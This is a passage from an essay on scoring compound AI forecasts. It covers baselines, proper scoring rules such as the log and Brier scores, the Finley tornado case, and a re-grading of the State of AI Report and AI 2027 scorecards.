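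Graders will therefore tend to call successful predictions more obvious than they were, and failed predictions more far-fetched. Both errors hurt the forecaster, who gets too little credit for a bold success and looks foolish for a reasonable prediction that failed. Adding more graders doesn't help much, because they all know the outcome.

Difficulty ratings are still better than treating every claim alike. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, worked with the research group Arb to check predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought seriously about future technology but had not become famous for being right. Arb offered $5 for each error readers found. Its data sheet has separate columns for correctness and difficulty, so a reader can check whether a writer's successes were mostly easy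 ones. But Arb's researchers rated difficulty decades after the predictions, so hindsight could have affected those ratings even if every grade for correctness was right.

### Where to find a baseline

The best evidence of how obvious part of a prediction was is a forecast that other people recorded at the time. The superforecasters' and experts' estimates for the Olympiad gold medal, for example, can't change now that everyone knows the result. But the people who answered may not be typical of informed people, and the question rarely matches the prediction exactly. AI winning a gold medal "by 2025" may have a very different probability from AI winning one in 2025 under the same rules as the students.

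Prediction markets collect the views of people who lose money when they are wrong. *The copier line* tested entrants to ForecastBench, a forecasting contest, on questions that came with a market price. In 527 tests, 442 entrants did worse than the price they had been given, and none did reliably better after correcting for the number of tests. A market price is therefore a hard baseline to beat. However, most AI predictions have no market, and the price in a market with few traders may reflect one person's opinion. The grader should use the price from just before the prediction appeared, in case the prediction moved the market.

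If there is no recorded forecast, a grader can extend a trend using data available at the time. This works even decades later, but the result depends on the starting point and the growth rate. At the start of 2025, a widely used estimate of the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $4.7 billion, partly based on data from the previous August. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, to at most $14 billion by the end of the year. Tripling the more accurate starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. A trend also gives only a single number, and to turn it into a probability, the grader has to look at how far similar trends missed in the past.

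A grader can also use a language model trained only on text from before the prediction to estimate the probability of every component without hindsight. But developers' estimates of when the training data ends may be wrong, and later rounds of training can add newer information, so the grader should first test the model for information about events after its supposed cutoff. The model's estimates may also be poor or inconsistent, as OptimismBench found, and few usable models have cutoffs early enough for older predictions. For now, these models are most useful for filling gaps left by better sources.

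When these sources disagree, the grader should keep the range of baselines. A component with baselines of 5% and 15% has a surprisal between 2.7 and 4.3 bits, and is speculative either way. If the baselines range from 30% to 95%, the grader can't be confident that the forecaster deserves much credit.

### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

A survey from the start of 2025 provides some of the most useful baselines for recent AI predictions. On the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted test scores, AI risks, company revenue and public opinion for the end of the year. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed the results. Many forecasters also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

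| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
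| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Suppose someone had predicted in January 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would pass 40% and that the three companies' revenue would pass $30 billion. Both came true, and a hit rate would count them equally, but the second was much more surprising. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, so the first component had a baseline of about 50% and a surprisal of one bit. For revenue, 42% of the 111 usable intervals did not contain the result, and because the median forecast was so low, most of these probably ended below $30 billion. Someone whose 80% interval ends below a figure usually gives less than a 10% chance of passing it.

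The survey also recorded probabilities for changes in OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. Both happened, with surprisals of 0.7 and 1.7 bits. Forecasters gave a 40% chance that the rating for persuasion would rise to high, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. A grader should void any prediction that depended on it.

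These baselines depend on when the forecasts were made. In December 2024, after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 forecasters on its leaderboard answered before o3 and 275 answered after it. A prediction about mathematics from early December should be compared only with the first group.

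The forecasters were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and X, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their medians are a reasonable baseline for a forecaster who claims more foresight than other people in AI safety. For one who claims only more foresight than the public, they may be too demanding a baseline on AI capabilities, though not always, since the group underestimated the companies' revenue.

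A more basic limit for compound predictions is that the survey's questions covered each result separately. It therefore gives no probability that revenue would pass $30 billion if test scores rose as expected, or that better models would be the cause. A grader can use it to find baselines for A and for B, but not for the claim that A leads to B. To get that baseline, someone has to ask the conditional question before the results are known.

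## How should credit be divided among the parts?

In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, predicted whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He was right 96.6% of the time, but would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always predicted no tornado. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the combined results.

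| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley predicted no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out the "serious fallacy" of treating the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult. He estimated that 100 tornado warnings issued at random would have been right about 1.8 times, and gave Finley credit only for the successes beyond that. The philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle soon proposed other measures.

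| Measure | What it compares | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Correct forecasts with all forecasts | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Gilbert (1884) | Correct warnings with all warnings and tornadoes, after removing lucky hits | 0.22 | 0 |
| Peirce (1884) | Share of tornadoes predicted with share of quiet periods given a false alarm | 0.52 | 0 |
| Doolittle (1888) | Hit rate with the hit rate expected from luck | 0.36 | 0 |

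All three new measures give no credit for always predicting "no tornado", but they give Finley different scores. Doolittle doubted that any such number was worth much. He thought the mistake was averaging results for "heterogeneous classes of predictions". A hit rate for a compound prediction also averages results for different kinds of predictions.

Gilbert could estimate luck from the table because Finley had predicted the same kind of event thousands of times. The parts of an AI forecast are usually different one-time events, so each part needs its own baseline. The forecaster also has to give a probability for each part, and the grader needs a rule for scoring that probability.

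### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. A rule is strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score.

Some rules that look reasonable fail this test. The *Scores FAQ* on the forecasting website Metaculus discusses a rule that awards the probability given to whatever happened. Suppose someone is asked for the chance that a fair die lands on six. The true answer, one in six, scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80.

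The two most common strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic (log) score. If q is the forecaster's probability, the Brier score is (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. The log score is ln q when the event happens and ln(1 − q) when it doesn't, so the best possible score is zero and all others are negative.

To check that both are strictly proper, suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p. The expected Brier penalty is

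p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p. The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the score is highest at q = p.

### Why the number of steps doesn't change the log score

Suppose a forecaster predicts a chain of events A, B and C, and gives them probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, each conditional on the earlier events. By the chain rule, the forecaster's probability for the whole chain is q₁q₂q₃. If all three events happen, then

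ln(q₁q₂q₃) = ln q₁ + ln q₂ + ln q₃.

The left side is the log score for the chain as a single claim, and the right side is the sum of the scores for its steps. If A happens but B doesn't, the sum is ln q₁ + ln(1 − q₂), which is the log of the probability the forecaster gave to that result. The total always depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, however many steps the grader uses to describe it.

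The Brier score lacks this property. Suppose a forecaster gives a chain a 64% chance, and it comes true.

| How the grader divides the chain | Total log score | Total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One step at 64% | −0.446 | 0.130 |
| Two steps at 80% | −0.446 | 0.080 |
| Four steps at about 89% | −0.446 | 0.045 |

A grader can bring the Brier penalty for a chain that comes true as close to zero as they like by dividing it into enough steps. If the chain fails, dividing it raises the penalty. For example, a failed chain that was given a 64% chance has a penalty of 0.41 when scored as one step. If it is divided into two steps with an 80% chance each, the penalty is 0.64 if the first step fails and 0.68 if the second fails.

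The log score can also change if the grader records less detail. A grader who records only that the two-step chain failed would score it as ln 0.36, or −1.02. A grader who records that it failed at the second step would score it as ln(0.8 × 0.2), or −1.83, because the forecaster gave that failure a lower probability. Graders therefore need to record the same level of detail for every forecaster they compare.

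Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, prove that, apart from rescaling, the log score is the only strictly proper rule that is unaffected by how a prediction is divided and depends only on the probability given to what happened. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows why the second condition matters with an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana. One person gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing. Another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins, and the second person gave that result a higher probability, but the first gets a better Brier score because they divided the rest more evenly between a draw and a loss.

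### Credit relative to the baseline

A log score on its own still favours forecasters who choose easy questions. To correct for this, the grader can subtract the score that the baseline probability, b, would have received. The credit for a component is then

- ln(q/b) if it comes true
- ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)) if it fails.

If the grader sets the baseline b without using the forecaster's own forecast, the forecaster can't change the amount subtracted, so the rule remains strictly proper. Forecasters who repeat the baseline score zero whatever happens, so they gain nothing by padding a prediction with obvious claims. A correct prediction can earn at most the component's surprisal, which is measured here in natural logarithms and can be converted to bits by dividing by 0.69.

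The credit can also be explained in terms of betting, as Roulston does in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"*. Suppose a bookmaker thinks an event has a 10% chance and offers fair odds. A forecaster with $100 who thinks the chance is 60% bets $60 on the event and $40 against it. The forecaster ends up with $600 if the event happens and $44 if it doesn't. Dividing each amount by the original $100 and taking the natural logarithm gives the two possible credits for that component, 1.79 and −0.81.

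Suppose the forecaster gave each of the eight obvious claims in the nine-part forecast a probability of 0.97, and gave 0.60 to the ninth, that a government would take control of an AI laboratory. The eight obvious claims come true and the ninth does not.

| Components | Forecaster's probability, q | Baseline, b | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight obvious | 0.97 each | 0.95 each | All come true | +0.17 |
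| One speculative | 0.60 | 0.10 | Fails | −0.81 |
| Total | | | Hit rate of 89% | −0.64 |

A bettor who followed this forecaster's probabilities on all nine claims would have turned $100 into about $53. If the ninth claim had come true, the total credit would have been +1.96. If one of the eight obvious claims had failed, it alone would have lost the forecaster 0.51, three times what all eight together earned by coming true.

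Raising the ninth claim's baseline from 5% to 15% changes this forecast's total only from −0.70 to −0.59. The baseline would have mattered much more if the claim had come true, because the claim would have earned 2.48 with the lower baseline and 1.39 with the higher one. Graders should therefore take particular care over the baselines for surprising successes.

Converting the credit into a percentage of the most the forecaster could have gained can encourage dishonest forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery warn that ratios of this kind are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Prizes for passing a threshold also encourage dishonesty. MacKay explains that a forecaster in second place near the end of a tournament may do better by exaggerating and hoping to get lucky.

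### Half credit and other alternatives

The same nine-part forecast can get very different grades.

| Rule | Grade | What it rewards | Is it proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Wrong | Leaving out doubtful claims | Yes, but not strictly |
| Half credit | 50% | Adding a safe claim to a doubtful one | No |
| Equal weights (hit rate) | 89% | Adding many safe claims | Yes, but not strictly |
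| Credit weighted by importance, with the ninth claim counting five times | −3.89 | Knowing more than others about important claims | Strictly, if the weights are fixed in advance |
| Unweighted credit | −0.64 | Knowing more than others about any claim | Strictly |

All-or-nothing grading and hit rates are proper if someone else chooses the questions, because forecasters do best by giving the answer they think more likely. But a forecaster who is 51% sure of an answer gets the same grade as one who is 99% sure of it. These rules also work badly when forecasters choose their own claims, because all-or-nothing grading discourages them from adding an uncertain claim they have good reason to believe, while a hit rate encourages them to pad their predictions with easy claims.

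Half credit can reward a forecaster for adding an easy claim. Suppose a forecaster predicts B, which has a 10% chance, and gets one point if it happens. The expected grade is 0.10. If the forecaster instead predicts "A and B", where A is an unrelated claim with a 95% chance, and gets half a point for each part that comes true, the expected grade rises to 0.525, even though the whole prediction is less likely to be right. If A and B were graded by surprisal, A would account for only 2% of the total. Half credit is a reasonable approximation only when the two parts were about equally surprising.

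Partial credit also distorts the probabilities that forecasters report. If the grader uses the Brier score and treats a partly correct prediction as an outcome of 0.5, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 52.5%, even though they believe the probability that both A and B will happen is 9.5%.

In 1891, the meteorologist H. H. Clayton recommended giving more weight to forecasts of important weather, "even though the weighting be somewhat arbitrary". *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that multiplying a proper score by a positive constant keeps it proper, so a grader can safely count one component five times as much as another. If the grader later splits a component, each piece should keep the component's full weight. Otherwise, the split will change the total.

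The weight must not depend on whether the component comes true. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how outcome-dependent weights make a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose a grader uses the log score but counts a forecast ten times as much if a catastrophe happens. Someone who believes the chance of catastrophe is 5% would then get the best expected score by reporting 34%.

### Void components and unfinished forecasts

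The log score leaves out void components automatically. Suppose a forecaster gives a licensing law a 40% chance of passing and says that, if it passes, the courts have a 90% chance of upholding it. If the law fails, the log score is ln 0.60, and the 90% doesn't affect it. The forecaster has no reason to misreport the 90%, because it counts only if the law passes.

Sometimes the forecaster gives a plain probability for the later step instead. If the forecaster gave a 36% chance that the courts would uphold the law and a 40% chance that it would pass, the grader can divide the first by the second to get a 90% chance that the courts would uphold the law if it passed. This works only when the later step is impossible without the earlier one. A company could move its training abroad with or without the law, so the grader should score the plain probability for that prediction even if the law fails.

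Claims with distant deadlines need a different rule. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2027, but it usually can't fail until 2030. If a grader in 2027 counts the successes and marks everything else as pending, the score will be biased in the forecaster's favor. The simplest solution is to wait until the deadline to grade any of these claims. Metaculus instead averages each forecaster's scores over the whole period, using a score of zero for the time between an early result and the deadline.

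A similar problem arises when people look for successful predictions only after something dramatic has happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be judged only after a crisis have a reason to exaggerate its probability, because nobody will check their forecasts if no crisis comes. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing which forecasts to grade before they know the results.

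### Near misses

Suppose someone predicts that an AI system will pass a particular test in 2027, and it passes in February 2028. Scoring the prediction as a complete failure seems harsh, but a grader who decides afterwards that it was close enough may be more generous to some forecasters than to others. Clayton argued in 1889 that graders should state in advance how much leeway they will allow.

A grader who allows extra latitude should also change the baseline. If an event had a 10% chance of happening in 2027 and a 30% chance of happening from 2026 through 2028, a grader who accepts all three years should use the 30% baseline. The forecaster's probability should cover the same three years.

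It is better still if the forecaster gives a probability for each year. In the following example, the event happens in 2028.

| | 2027 | 2028 | Later or never | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 15% | 75% | 0 |
| Forecaster 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | +0.29 |
| Forecaster 2 | 60% | 5% | 35% | −1.10 |

Both forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year, but the first gave more probability to 2028 than the baseline did. The grader can reward that extra probability without deciding whether the prediction was close enough.

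The log score depends only on the probability given to the correct date. If the closeness of the other dates matters, a grader can use the continuous ranked probability score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) describe in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. It is the sum of the Brier penalties for every possible cutoff, such as "the event has happened by the end of 2027". Suppose two people each gave 20% to the correct year, 2028, but one gave 60% to 2027 and the other gave 60% to 2030. Both split their remaining 20% equally between the other two years in the range 2027 to 2030. Their log scores would be identical, but their total penalties, with one cutoff per year, would be 0.41 and 0.86.

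Forecasters often predict quantities as ranges. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes a proper rule that penalizes both wide ranges and distant misses. For an 80% interval, the penalty is one tenth of its width, plus the distance from the result to the nearest end if the result falls outside. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion in 2025, so a range of $10–20 billion would get a penalty of 11.4, while a range of $10–35 billion would get 2.5. For quantities that could vary by a factor of a thousand, such as computing power, Greenberg recommends a version that measures ratios instead of differences.

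### Correlated components and luck

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions that will all come true if AI progress speeds up and all fail if it doesn't. Each has a baseline of 10%, and the forecaster gives each 60%. Scoring them separately gives a total of +17.9 if progress speeds up and −8.1 if it doesn't. But there was only one uncertain event, so the total should be +1.79 or −0.81.

Conditional probabilities prevent the double counting here, as they do with the model's test and automated programming. Once the first prediction has come true, both the forecaster and the baseline should give the other nine a probability of 100%, so those nine add nothing to the score. If nobody has recorded the conditional probabilities, the grader can reduce the weight of related parts before knowing the results, as Metaculus does in its tournaments.

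Even with the right credit rule, a forecaster can get a good total by luck. If the baselines are correct, someone who bets against them will, on average, end with the amount of money they started with. Their chance of multiplying it by 20 or more is therefore at most 1 in 20, since a higher chance would raise the average above the starting amount. A factor of 20 corresponds to a total credit of about 3, so luck would produce a total of +3 or more on a list chosen in advance at most 5% of the time. The nine-part forecast couldn't have reached +3, because it would have earned only 1.96 if every part had come true.

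Small differences between forecasters take much longer to detect. MacKay calculates that someone whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points on questions with roughly even odds still has about a 16% chance of beating a perfectly informed forecaster over 100 questions. He won his department's World Cup forecasting tournament in 2010, but by such a small margin that he thinks he was probably lucky.

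### Forecasts without probabilities

Many AI forecasts say only that something will happen. If a grader treats this as a probability of 100%, one wrong forecast produces an infinite penalty, and few forecasters mean to claim that much certainty. The best solution is to ask forecasters for probabilities before the outcomes are known. Otherwise the grader has to choose the probabilities, and that choice can determine the score.

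Suppose the nine-part forecast included no probabilities. A grader who interprets every "will" as 90% gets a total of −2.63, and even the obvious successes lose credit because 90% is below their baseline. Another grader might assume that a forecaster who predicts something thinks its odds are five times the baseline odds. This implies 99% for each obvious claim and 36% for the speculative one, and gives a total of −0.01. Neither interpretation is clearly right, so a grader should choose one or more in advance, apply them to every forecaster, and report how much the totals differ.

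If someone has made many similar forecasts, a grader can take the probabilities from their record. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's warnings and 0.9% of his predictions of no tornado, compared with 1.8% of all periods. With the first two figures as his probabilities and 1.8% as the baseline, he gets a total credit of about +63 over the 2,803 forecasts. This is somewhat generous because the probabilities come from the same forecasts being graded. With enough data, a grader should estimate them from one part of the record and test them on another. Even so, Finley clearly knew something about tornadoes, though his hit rate obscured it.

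### Is the log score too harsh?

*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions the economist Reinhard Selten's criticism that the log score has no lower limit and is too sensitive to small changes in probability. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the score if the event happens but subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't. Greenberg worries that a single mistake could ruin a forecaster's total, and that forecasters penalized this way may become too cautious. After MacKay's department switched to log scores, some players who gambled near the end of a tournament finished with scores of minus infinity.

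But this sensitivity is useful for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The difference between 1% and 0.01% could decide whether a government spends money on prevention, so a grader should want to distinguish the two forecasts. *Decoding the Atmosphere* (2024) argues for logarithmic scores in weather forecasting partly for this reason.

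A limit on extreme probabilities avoids infinite penalties. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. But if a grader caps each step of a twenty-step chain at 99%, the forecaster can't give the whole chain more than 82%. It is better to apply the limit to the probability of the complete result.

A grader can also calculate the Brier score to see whether a few extreme forecasts determine the ranking. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The grader should therefore choose the main rule before seeing the results. An advantage of the log score for compound predictions is that nobody can improve a grade by dividing the prediction differently.

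### Surprise and importance

Giving more credit for surprising predictions can reward trivial ones. Someone who correctly predicts that a company will name its next model after a particular river might earn more credit than someone who correctly predicts a large rise in unemployment. The first person may have known more than others, but few people would base a decision on a model's name.

Importance weights can help if graders agree on them in advance, but a weighted total reflects the importance assigned to each part as well as how much the forecaster knew. Readers need the unweighted credit, preferably separated by subject, to decide whom to trust. When they are deciding what to do, they need to know how the forecasts would change that decision.

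Finley's forecasts had practical value despite their many false alarms. Suppose a business could take precautions that would prevent all its losses from a tornado. The chance of a tornado in its district was 28% after a warning and 0.9% otherwise, so the business should follow Finley's forecasts if the precautions cost between 0.9% and 28% of the possible loss. Always predicting "no tornado" would have been right more often, but it would have given the business no way to decide when to prepare.

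## What do published AI scorecards look like when the parts are scored separately?

The credit rule requires a probability for every component, and almost no published AI scorecard includes these. Most graders mark whole forecasts as hits, misses or something in between. But they often explain their marks, so readers can tell which part of a forecast came true, and other people sometimes wrote down probabilities when the forecasts appeared. This is enough to re-score several well-known records, at least roughly.

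### The State of AI Report's record

Every year since 2018, the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, Air Street Capital, have published a handful of forecasts in the State of AI Report and graded them the following year. By October 2026 they had graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

| Forecasts made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Full hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
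| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

When only full hits count, the 2025 forecasts scored by far the worst of any year. With half credit for partial hits, they scored slightly better than the 2018 forecasts, so a reader needs to know what counted as a partial hit.

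The official definition of a partial is a forecast that got the direction right but failed a specific condition. The authors have not applied this definition consistently. In 2023 they predicted that a generative AI media company would be investigated over misuse in the 2024 US election. This hadn't happened when they graded it, but they called it partial because there was "still time". They also predicted that year a training run costing more than $1 billion. That hadn't happened either, and they graded it a miss.

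Some of the hits are generous too. One 2021 forecast was that a small image-recognition model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. According to State of AI Report, the best candidate reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. The model missed both conditions, but the report counted the forecast as a hit. It gave only a partial to a 2019 forecast that a Google breakthrough in quantum computing would lead to at least five new companies, even though the breakthrough happened and about four companies appeared.

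The authors also compare subjects. With half credit, their forecasts made from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry but 38% each on geopolitics and investment. They conclude that they are better at predicting what AI companies will do than what governments and dealmakers will do. They may be right, but they made only four forecasts each on geopolitics and investment. Without baselines, it's also possible that their industry forecasts were easier.

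### The ten forecasts from 2025

In October 2025, soon after the latest forecasts came out, a commentator on AI published a probability for each one, and adjusted some of the probabilities after seeing prices on the prediction market Manifold. The table lists these probabilities beside the published grades and the reasons for those grades. Two of the commentator's answers were vague, and the table uses 22% for both.

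| Forecast | What happened | What did not happen, or was unclear | Grade | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents make over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and spending on AI agent advertising hits $5 billion | Neither part | Both parts | Miss | 25% |
| A major lab returns to open models to win over the US government | Several companies released or promised open models | The motive | Hit | 15% |
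| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Three groups reported discoveries | Whether the discoveries were significant | Partial | 50% |
| An AI-driven attack triggers the first NATO or UN emergency debate on AI security | AI risks came before the UN Security Council | An emergency debate triggered by an attack | Partial | 12% |
| A game generated in real time is the year's most-watched on Twitch | Nothing | No such game made the top five | Miss | 5% |
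| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | Some discussion of neutral AI hubs | A doctrine | Miss | 22% |
| A film made with AI wins major praise and sparks a backlash | A festival's public vote, then a backlash | Broad praise | Partial | 80% |
| A Chinese lab takes first place on a major leaderboard | Kimi K3 led a web-development leaderboard | An overall lead, which the forecast did not require | Hit | 40% |
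| Opposition to data centers sweeps the US and sways some 2026 elections | Opposition became a campaign issue | The effect on the November results | Partial | 25% |
| Trump issues an order banning state AI laws, and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | An order against state AI laws | An outright ban, and the ruling | Partial | 22% |

In *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) acknowledges that some of the forecasts combine a technical change with a market or political consequence. He argues that keeping every part lets the scorecard test the actual claim. Giving the whole forecast a single grade loses much of that advantage.

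President Trump signed the executive order in December 2025, two months after the forecast. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws through lawsuits and funding cuts, but MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, points out that the order cannot override those laws without Congress. A strict grader could therefore say that even the first half of the forecast failed.

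If the order counts, that half deserves real credit, because it was not obvious in advance. The commentator's version of the forecast was that Trump would issue "an unconstitutional executive order", with no mention of a court ruling, so the 22% is closer to a baseline for the order alone. Manifold put the order at 19%, and the two language models that the commentator consulted both gave 35%. At those probabilities, the order was worth between 1.5 and 2.4 bits, about as much as many of the full hits.

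The ruling was always less likely, because a case would have had to reach the Supreme Court and be decided within ten months of the order. The order's design made it harder still, because lawsuits against the states test whether the state laws are valid, not whether the order is. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, an essay written before the grading, said that injunctions from lower courts would support a partial grade. If the lawsuits never reached the Supreme Court in time, it said, "the miss is ours". State of AI Report later found no Supreme Court ruling and graded the forecast partial anyway. That grade fits its general definition of a partial, but not the test the essay had set for this forecast.

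*Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026* (2025), a blog post from three days after the forecasts appeared, already mentions the Supreme Court, which suggests that the authors did not add the ruling later. The commentator seems to have shortened the forecast. If an order had a 22% chance, and the Court had a 10% chance of striking it down in time, the full forecast had a probability of about 2%.

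**Data centers.** Plenty of evidence supports the first half. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that hundreds of American jurisdictions have adopted or begun pauses, bans or restrictions, and that New York became the first state with a one-year moratorium on large data centers. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) says that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects.

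But the trend was visible when Benaich made the forecast. His 2025 edition already cited $64 billion of projects that had reportedly been blocked or delayed amid local opposition. Less than a month later, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) described data centers as an issue in that November's elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. The speculative half of the forecast was that the issue would change results in 2026, and the authors graded it before that year's November vote.

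The forecasters' test for that half was also fairly easy to pass. State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* lists a campaign ad, a debate or a poll among the evidence that could show a project had "materially shaped" a race. An ad shows only that a candidate thought the issue would win votes. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* puts this forecast at the top of its list, while noting that the official grade was partial. This is credit transfer by the forecasters themselves, although they disclose the partial grade.

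**Shopping agents.** State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* cites an estimate that AI influenced about 20% of the world's online holiday sales in 2025, or $262 billion. A lenient grader could have used that figure to declare the 5% threshold passed. The article applies a stricter test and counts only purchases that an agent completed, which no major retailer reports separately. It also acknowledges that nobody publishes figures for advertising spending aimed at agents. When a forecaster adds a condition that nobody measures, the prediction is almost impossible to score as a hit, and a grader learns little from a miss.

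The forecast about open models was one of only two full hits, and the more surprising one, since its probability was only 15%. The authors counted it as a hit because Poolside and NVIDIA released open models, Reflection promised to, and major labs publicly supported American open models. None of this shows that a major lab changed course to please the government. If the forecast is split into an action and a motive, it looks much like the five partial hits.

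### Did the forecasts beat the baseline?

The ten probabilities add up to 2.96, so the commentator expected about three full hits and got two. With half credit for partial hits, the total rises to 4.5, and the forecasts seem to have beaten the baseline easily.

That comparison is unfair because the commentator was estimating the chance of a full hit, so the baseline also needs half credit for partial hits. Of the 59 earlier forecasts, 28 were not full hits, and the authors graded eight of those as partials. If the same share of the commentator's seven expected failures were partials, the baseline would score 4.0. In 2025, the authors gave partials to five of the eight forecasts that fell short, and at that rate the baseline would score 5.2.

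| Rule | The ten forecasts | The baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Full hits only | 2 | 3.0 |
| Half credit, with partials as common as in earlier years | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Half credit, with partials as common as in 2025 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The verdict changes twice across the rows, although every row covers the same events. None of the gaps is large. If the commentator's probabilities were right and the forecasts were independent, there was a 37% chance of two or fewer full hits.

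The credit rule gives a harsher result, but that result depends on an assumption about what the authors believed. If they thought the odds of each forecast were five times the commentator's odds, the list scores −5.7 bits with two full hits and would have needed five full hits for a positive score.

Other baselines would change the numbers somewhat. The two language models' individual estimates add up to 3.4 and 2.5. All three totals are hard to reconcile with *The Year AI Went Industrial*, which describes these forecasts as "matters of course".

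### Two grades that may have changed

State of AI Report's scorecard now grades two of its 2024 forecasts as partial. One was that a foreign state's investment of at least $10 billion in a large US AI lab would trigger a national security review, and the other was that the EU would apply its AI Act more softly than expected. The commentator listed both as "no" when going through the grades in October 2025, which raises a question about the report's promise that verdicts are "never quietly revised".

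The authors' overall score at the time, 5 out of 10, doesn't settle the matter, because there were five full hits either way. Slide 10 of the 2025 edition has the original verdicts. If it shows two misses, the change raised the half-credit score from 50% to 60% for 2024 and from 56% to 57% for the whole record, but didn't affect the strict hit rate.

The difference is small, and both forecasts were borderline. One reader thought the authors could have given themselves seven or eight out of ten that year. But a scorecard whose middle category changes needs a dated log of those changes, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a change corrects an error or reflects a more generous standard.

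### AI 2027: one scenario, many headlines

*AI 2027* made numerical predictions for 2025, which its team graded by pace. A pace of 100% means that a quantity, such as revenue, moved as fast as predicted, and 50% means half as fast. The best-known result is 65%, but the team has published several others.

| Date | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Average across categories of prediction | 58–66% |
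| February 2026 | Mean of individual predictions | 75% |
| February 2026 | Median of individual predictions | 84% |
| July 2026 | Preliminary update | About 75% |
| August 2026 | New grading, without some of the older predictions | 70–90% |
| November 2026 | How much AI is speeding up AI progress | 5 months ahead |

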